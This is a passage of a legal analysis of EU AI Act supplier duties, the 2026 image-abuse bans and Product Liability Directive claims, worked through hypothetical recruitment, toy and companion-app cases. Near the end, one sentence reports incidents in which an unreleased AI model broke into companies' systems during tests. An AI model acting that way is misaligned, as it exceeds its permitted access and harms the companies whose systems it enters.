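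Even then, the AI is high-risk only if toy law requires an outside assessment. EU toy law generally lets manufacturers assess their own toys if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant hazards, and otherwise requires an outside examination. Under the 2026 amendment, a toymaker with high-risk AI can still assess its own toys, but only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One standard has been published so far, so this option is not yet of much use.

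Under Article 25(3), the toymaker counts as the filter's provider if the filter is high-risk and comes with the bear under the toymaker's name. The vendor that built the filter becomes a supplier and must help the toymaker under their written agreement.

### The bans that began in December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned two kinds of AI system, whatever their level of risk. The first produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and includes apps that "undress" people in photographs. The second produces child sexual abuse material. The fine for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

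Selling a system is illegal if producing such material is its purpose. It is also illegal if the material is a foreseeable result, users can produce it repeatedly without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. A company that merely uses the system breaks the ban only if it does so to make the material.

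Suppose the recruitment tool also tidies up applicants' profile photographs, using an image model and an image filter that its maker bought. An employee at a customer company uploads an applicant's photograph and asks for a nude version. The maker didn't intend this use, but any seller of a photo editor can foresee it. Whether the tool is legal therefore depends on its safeguards, and in practice perhaps mainly on the bought filter.

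The official explanation of the ban lists possible safeguards, including filtering, cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, restricting use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing it. A single missed image would not automatically make the tool illegal. But if a filter stopped 98% of 1,000 attempts, the tool would still produce 20 such images, and neither the ban nor the explanation sets a minimum percentage that a filter must stop.

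The tool's maker is responsible for the safeguards because it puts the system on the market. The wording makes no exception for safeguards bought from another company. The ban probably doesn't apply to the filter vendor, whose product does not generate images. The ban covers AI systems, not models, so it may not apply to a company that supplied only the image model. That company would, however, be responsible for any image generator sold under its own name. The employee who made the request could face consequences under other laws, including criminal law.

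The maker therefore depends heavily on a product it does not control. An update that makes the filter worse could leave the tool without adequate safeguards. When somebody reports misuse, the maker has to correct it and may need the vendor's help. If that help is slow, the safest course is to switch off the photo feature. The maker's right to a written agreement under Article 25(4) starts only a year after the ban. The maker of an ordinary photo app never gets that right, because Article 25(4) covers only high-risk systems. Both would have to obtain test results and notice of updates through their contracts.

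### Which authority investigates

The amended Article 75 divides supervision between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office supervises a system if one company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. It also supervises AI that belongs to a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions apply to some sensitive uses and to AI in regulated products such as toys.

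| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Recruitment tool with a bought model | National authority |
| Recruitment tool sold by the company that made the model | AI Office |
| Recruitment tool built into a very large platform such as LinkedIn | AI Office |
| Chatbot toy | National authority |

In the applicant's case, a national authority would investigate the tool's maker, while the AI Office would supervise the model provider. The AI Office would also supervise the filter vendor if the vendor built the filter on its own general-purpose model. Otherwise a national authority would supervise the vendor, possibly one in another country.

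This division has advantages, because the AI Office can develop expertise in a small number of large models and a national authority is more likely to know the country's employers and employment law. But the filter and the model harmed the applicant together, since the filter blocked her answer and the model ranked her low because the answer was blank. An authority that looks at only one of them may find little wrong.

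If a national authority investigating a high-risk system needs information about a general-purpose model and cannot get it, the Act lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This rule does not cover information about filters that aren't general-purpose models. If the authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into the matter, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A model provider that makes its own recruitment tool would deal with one supervisor for both products, which may give it a small advantage over competitors that buy their models.

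### Direct agreements or a chain

Suppose the recruitment tool's maker builds it on a ready-made assistant, whose vendor rents the model from a second company and the filter from a third. Article 25(4) refers only to agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. Schnurr observes that this wording favours what he calls a bilateral arrangement, in which the maker would need agreements with all three companies, though it may not know who two of them are. AI agents make this harder because they can call on outside services while running, and the companies providing those services may never learn that they have become part of a recruitment tool.

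Schnurr recommends passing information along a chain. The maker would have an agreement only with the assistant's vendor, which would get what it needed from its suppliers. He finds some support in the Act's introductory text, which refers to components that the provider itself incorporates into its system. A chain needs fewer contracts and uses each company's knowledge of its suppliers. But as Schnurr acknowledges, the Article largely does not specify what companies further up the chain owe one another, so their duties would depend heavily on their contracts.

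His other recommendations concern the limits of the duty and the way companies carry it out:

- Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under Article 25(4). Suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses, unless they knew about such a use and accepted it.
- Official guidance should help companies to tell legitimate requests from excessive ones. The more a component affects the risks of the whole system, the more the provider should be able to ask about it.
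- Agreements should cover what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide the information, and there may need to be a fallback when cooperation breaks down after an incident.
- Suppliers should publish general information, share more sensitive information privately, and give the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. They should announce some things unasked, such as updates, and provide others on request.
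- The AI Office should issue guidance that applies across industries and countries, with examples from real supply chains.

Schnurr also wants companies to pass information back to their suppliers. The recruitment tool's filter vendor has no contract with the model provider, so it will learn of a new model only if the tool's maker tells it.

CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and its project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper's views are Schnurr's own. Microsoft sells models and cloud services to other companies and would benefit from narrower duties for suppliers. Booking.com's interests are less clear because it may well buy more AI than it sells.

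The wording of the Act is a serious obstacle to Schnurr's first proposal. Article 25(4) gives suppliers no way to opt out, although Article 25(2) contains an opt-out. Lawmakers left this difference in place when they rewrote parts of both paragraphs in July 2026, a month after the paper appeared. Schnurr acknowledges the difference, but he fears that without a limit, rules meant for high-risk systems would spread to digital services generally. Suppliers might also refuse to sell to companies in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a great deal of good.

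That fear is more convincing for a small web service than for a large model provider, which could write one set of documents and give it to every high-risk customer. A broad right to refuse could leave the recruitment tool's maker with no suitable supplier willing to help it comply. Schnurr's exception for suppliers that knew about the use reduces this risk, but it also gives them a reason not to ask what their customers are building. Four of the five developer sign-up processes that PIRG tried for its imitation teddy bears already didn't include that question. The test of contribution, knowledge and control in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would apply to a supplier whether or not it had a direct contract.

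A chain can also lose information. If each company passes on nine warnings out of ten, a warning that needs three hand-offs arrives 73% of the time. Direct agreements avoid these losses, but the maker can only sign them with suppliers it can identify. The maker could use the chain for routine documents and ask for a direct contact at the model provider for urgent faults.

Official help with these choices has been slow. The Commission said in its May 2026 draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists others on substantial modification. The AI Office may, but need not, publish free model contract terms for suppliers and high-risk providers, and companies would not have to use them. Neither the Article 25 guidelines nor the model terms appear to have been published by early December 2026. The recruitment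 tool's maker then has just under a year to reach agreements with its suppliers.

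## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation when several companies contributed

A fine under the AI Act does not compensate the person who was harmed. In the EU, that person's main claim against the makers of a composed system will come under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes companies strictly liable for certain kinds of damage that their defective products cause, and replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software.

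The Directive covers products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the starting date by one day. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, unless a later change, such as a software update, is so substantial that the law treats the result as a new product.

### A companion app and a diagnosed injury

Suppose a German company launches a companion app for teenagers in February 2027. It rents a language model from a large American provider and buys a filter from a Dutch firm with twelve employees. For four months, the companion praises a fifteen-year-old girl for skipping meals. The filter scores most of these messages at about 0.2, and the app blocks only those that score 0.5 or more. Doctors diagnose an eating disorder, and the girl spends six weeks in hospital. Her family claims €400,000.

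| Company | Position under the Directive | When it is liable |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Manufacturer of the product | The app is defective, even if a bought part is the reason |
| Filter vendor | Manufacturer of a component | The filter is defective and made the app defective |
| Model provider | Manufacturer of a component | The model is defective and made the app defective |
| Cloud host | Possibly the provider of a related service | The hosting is defective and made the app defective |

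Article 4(1) includes software among products. The European Parliament and Council (2024) add in the preamble that this applies whether the software is stored on a phone or runs in the cloud. A component is anything, tangible or not, that is built into a product or connected to it. It can also be a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. The filter is most likely software in its own right, so its vendor will struggle to argue, as Character.AI's makers did in Florida, that it sells a service. A vendor that employed people to read the messages would have a stronger argument.

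The directive covers a free filter if a company supplies it commercially. It exempts open-source software that its developers offer outside any commercial activity, but an app company that builds such software into a product is still responsible for it.

The family's strongest claim is against the app company, because Article 8 makes it liable for defective components it chose to integrate. The family can show that the app was unsafe without identifying which part failed.

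If the American provider has no base in the EU, the family can also sue its importer or authorised representative there. Buyers of a toy like Kumma, whose maker is in Singapore, could do the same. They might also have a claim against an online marketplace, but only if the listing made the toy look like the marketplace's own product and the marketplace failed to name a responsible EU company within a month of being asked.

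### Which harms count

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble describes this as certified harm that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment, so the girl's eating disorder qualifies even if she has no physical injury. Four months of misery would not qualify without a diagnosis. The family can claim for hospital bills and other financial losses from the illness, and for pain and suffering as far as national law allows.

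The Directive also covers damage to private property and the destruction of private data. Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies.

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the Directive. Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover an airfare, and the job applicant whose answer about a gay charity was removed by the filter could not have claimed under it either. Companies cannot claim, because Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons.

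### When an app or a filter is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, including the needs of the product's intended users, so an app for teenagers has to be safe for teenagers. Under the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company cannot rely on a notice that the companion is not a doctor. Foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children, although the girl's own carelessness could still reduce the award under Article 13.

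Under Article 7(2)(i), if the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court must take into account that it failed to do so. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, but the provision also seems to fit a safety vendor's product well.

A filter is only partly comparable to a smoke alarm, because people expect an alarm to sound in practically every fire and no moderation filter is nearly that reliable. The filter's failure is also only one of the circumstances a court has to weigh. The vendor can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a filter that never misses. The family can reply that the vendor advertised protection against content about eating disorders and that its filter let through four months of it, which is much stronger evidence than a single missed message would be.

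The vendor might invoke Article 11(1)(e), the "development risk" defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a vendor cannot rely on its own failure to look. A known weakness does not qualify even if nobody can fix it, and researchers have known for years that filters miss veiled messages.

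Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this defence doesn't cover software within their control. If the filter worked at first and an update from the vendor later made it worse, the app company is still liable, because it agreed to let the vendor supply updates.

### Is a chatbot's answer only information?

The app company's best defence may be that the companion's remarks are information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper who had followed a printed tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The tip should have said two to five minutes, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

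The family can answer that a newspaper prints the same column for everyone, while the app wrote its remarks in response to what the girl told it. The preamble also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and mentions damage that software causes "through its execution". The family seems to have the stronger argument, particularly if they complain about the missing protection rather than a single sentence the app wrote. American judges made a similar distinction between content and design, which is no easier to make in Europe.

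### Proof and missing logs

The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 lets it rely on several presumptions, which the companies may rebut:

| What the court presumes | What the family has to show |
|---|---|
| The app was defective | The company withheld relevant evidence despite a duty to disclose it |
| The app was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
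| The app was defective | The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the illness | The app was defective, and such a defect typically causes such an illness |
| The defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the point in question is likely |

The preamble lists machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult. The family could benefit from the last presumption without explaining how the model or the filter works.

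The causal link may still be the hardest part to prove, because eating disorders have many causes. Courts are supposed to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and very few of those involve companion apps. The app company can also ask the family for evidence, including medical records that might show the girl was ill before she installed the app.

To obtain the companies' evidence, the family must first present enough facts to make its claim plausible. Under Article 9, the court can then order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It may also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would make four months of filter scores easier to interpret.

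The girl's phone probably contains the conversations. The app company should know the cut-off and what the app did after each score. The vendor knows which version of the filter was running and may have stored the scores, and the model provider has its own test results. But the disclosure duty applies to defendants, and the preamble leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A family that sues only the app company might never see the vendor's tests, which is a reason to sue the vendor too, even when the app company could pay the whole award.

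The outcome is less clear if the app company deleted its scores after 30 days. A product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective, but a companion app is probably not a high-risk system, so the AI Act's logging rules would not apply. The company would have nothing left to disclose, and a court might either treat the deletion as a failure to disclose or make the family rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

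### When the filter was right

Now suppose the filter scored the messages at 0.9 and flagged them, but the app showed them anyway because a programmer had never connected the flag to the blocking function. The family's claim against the app company hardly changes, because the girl read the same messages in the same unsafe app.

The claim against the vendor fails because its filter worked, and the app company cannot recover anything from the vendor afterwards. The result would be different if the vendor's instructions had wrongly said that flagged messages were held back automatically, because instructions help determine whether a product is defective.

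A component maker also has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from its manufacturer. The vendor could use it if the app company had ordered a version that ignored everything except explicit mentions of starvation. The model provider could use it if the app company's system prompt told the companion to support every choice the user made. American component law protects suppliers similarly, but under the Directive the supplier has to prove the defence.

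### How the companies settle afterwards

If the app, the filter and the model in the original example were all defective, the three companies would be jointly and severally liable under Article 12(1), so the family could collect the full €400,000 from any one of them. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit this liability.

A company that has paid compensation can seek recourse from the others under Article 14. The Directive leaves each company's share to national law, and the companies' contracts may cap what one can recover from another. If a court assigned 50% to the app company, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the model provider, and no contract limited recovery, an app company that had paid the family could recover €120,000 from the vendor and €80,000 from the model provider.

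The Dutch vendor may owe the app company nothing, because Article 12(2) lets a small software maker and its customer agree that the customer will not seek recourse for a defective component. With twelve employees, the vendor probably qualifies, as long as its turnover or balance sheet is small enough and it doesn't belong to a larger group. If the two companies made such an agreement, the app company would bear €320,000. Lawmakers wanted to protect innovation by small firms, and the app company could have factored the risk into the price when it signed the contract.

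The waiver does not bind the family. If the girl's parents sued the vendor first, it would have to pay €400,000 and then try to recover €280,000 from the other two companies. The waiver also appears to leave the model provider free to seek recourse from the vendor, because the Article covers only the manufacturer that integrated the software. The vendor, a firm of twelve people, could go bankrupt despite a rule intended to protect it.

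The family has three years to sue from the time it knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Its right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Which countries have changed their law

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs by late summer. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

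Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

An individual generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company, so an Austrian family with the same complaint would have to use the older national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. The family might also have a claim against the Austrian state for transposing the Directive late.

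Even where national laws exist, they will differ slightly. Finland still bars companies from using the development risk defence, while Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. The Directive does not clearly permit that, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

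### What disappeared with the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, and withdrew it in 2025. It would mainly have changed the rules on evidence in claims based on fault, such as negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a claimant sued them. If a claimant showed that a company broke a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI output, or lack of output, that led to the harm.

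EU equality law helps the rejected job applicant against the employer, but a claim against the filter vendor would depend on national fault rules. She would have to prove that the vendor was careless in not testing how its filter reacted to the word "gay", and that proper testing would have saved her answer. The withdrawn proposal would have helped her most to prove the second point.

National fault rules also govern most claims for purely financial loss, and claims against a business that used a defective AI product but did not make it. For instance, if a school recommended the companion app to its pupils, the girl's family would have to show that the school was careless.

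Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

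Van Sparrentak's call for rules that cover testing and development addresses the gap better than the comparisons with the charger and the AI Act. An AI app that injures somebody will soon be in much the same legal position as the charger, and the AI Act, however comprehensive, provides no compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during tests. Companies whose systems an unreleased model broke into could not use the Product Liability Directive, because it compensates only individuals and exempts a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service.

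### Joint liability or separate shares

Joint liability can be hard on a company that contributed little. The model provider, with a 20% share, might have to pay the whole award because it is the only defendant with money. Under the main alternative, each company pays the family only its own share. For the €400,000 award, the difference appears when somebody cannot pay:

| Companies unable to pay | Family receives under joint liability | Family receives under separate shares |
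|---|---|---|
| None | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Filter vendor | €400,000 | €280,000 |
| App company | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| App company and filter vendor | €400,000 | €80,000 |

The model provider can check its customers' finances, ask for proof of insurance and charge more for risky uses, while the girl can do none of this. Joint liability also gives the provider a reason to find out who is building what with its model, but it may make the provider refuse small customers, including good ones. Joint liability only helps if the solvent company is liable. If the model was not defective and the other two companies were bankrupt, the family would get nothing.

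Separate shares are also difficult to calculate. In the example, the girl would have been safe if the model had not written the messages, if the filter had caught them or if the app had used a cut-off of 0.2. Any one of these changes would have prevented the whole injury, so by that measure each fault is responsible for 100% of it. A court therefore has to compare the companies' conduct, and under separate shares the family would have to wait for that comparison to learn what each company owed.

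*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides an AI system into layers of human decisions, from choosing what the model optimises for to deploying and monitoring it. It proposes grading each company's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. On that basis, the app company would carry the largest share, because it chose teenagers as its audience and set the cut-off. The vendor is harder to place in these layers because Hilbert assigns guardrails to deployment, but a bought filter is itself a machine-learning system, with an objective and training data that somebody else chose.

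Some of his legal claims are unreliable. He says the company in the *Workday* case was held liable as the principal of an AI agent, although the judge only allowed the claim to proceed, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. But he acknowledges that how to divide liability remains unsettled when many parties build one system, and he looks partly to environmental law for an answer.

America's Superfund law of 1980, which deals with the clean-up of toxic waste, shows how liability could be divided among several companies. When courts cannot separate the damage, they have generally held the polluters jointly liable, and a company that pays can recover from the others what the court considers fair. If there is a reasonable basis for dividing the damage, however, each polluter may owe only its part. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railway companies had owned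 part of a contaminated site in California. The trial judge multiplied their share of the area (19%), of the time (45%) and of the pollution from the relevant chemicals (66%) to get about 6%, then raised the result to 9% to allow for errors. The US Supreme Court accepted this. The main polluter had gone out of business, so the public authorities were left with most of the bill.

An AI system has no acreage to measure, so the better part of the precedent to borrow seems to be joint liability toward the family, with the companies' shares settled later. The Directive does roughly the same. The test of contribution, knowledge and control in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would fit the later stage well, after the girl has been paid and the companies are disputing their shares.

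### Making the developer or the user pay

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies the question with a mathematical economic model. An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a patient, and an AI tool recommends one of them. The tool is either reliable and always right, or hallucinating and right half the time by chance. The developer can spend money to make the tool more reliable, but the expert does not see how much it spends. The expert can pay to check a recommendation, although the check may miss a hallucination. If the patient is harmed, the expert's reputation suffers some damage.

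In an invented example, an operation is worth €10,000 to the surgeon and harms one patient in five, and each harm costs €100,000. The tool is reliable 80% of the time, and a check finds half of its hallucinations. When the tool recommends operating, the risk of harm falls from 20% to about 2.7%. A check is then worth about €680 to a surgeon who must pay for the harm. It is worth nothing to the surgeon if the developer pays and the surgeon has no reputation to lose. If the tool is reliable 98% of the time, a check is worth only about €60, even to a surgeon who pays.

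De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable produces the right amount of checking but gives the developer no reason to improve the tool. They therefore favour expert liability only where checking is essential, and developer liability where the technology is already accurate enough. Under a compromise rule, the expert would escape liability only by checking. This leaves even fewer situations where the expert alone should pay, but courts would need to know whether the expert had checked.

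One less intuitive result is that a better tool can make things worse for a while, because it discourages checks that are still worth making. Another is that when experts get better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in avoiding them.

This model fits the companion app imperfectly, because no expert reads each message before the girl does and the model doesn't include a separate filter vendor. It fits a doctor using a bought diagnostic tool much better. In the EU, the tool's developer would be strictly liable for a defect, while the doctor would usually be liable only for carelessness under national law, so both would have some reason to be careful.

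### The incentive not to look

Liability may also discourage companies from investigating their own products. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that developers who fear lawsuits have less reason to study and disclose new risks, although society depends on them to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan still supports liability, and would let American juries infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, much as the Directive presumes a defect. But he argues that liability must be combined with regulation that applies before harm occurs, so that public bodies or neutral experts can check whether developers are looking for risks properly.

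The Product Liability Directive reduces this problem by ruling out ignorance as a defence if somebody else could have discovered the defect. It also adds to the problem, because a filter vendor that tests its product on veiled messages about eating disorders and finds that it misses 55% of them has created a document that the girl's family can demand in court. Without that document, the family might still win with the help of a presumption, but its case would be harder.

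The AI Act's testing duties would counter that incentive for a high-risk system such as the recruitment tool. The companion app is probably not high-risk, so the pressure to test would have to come mostly from its customers, its insurer or the app store.
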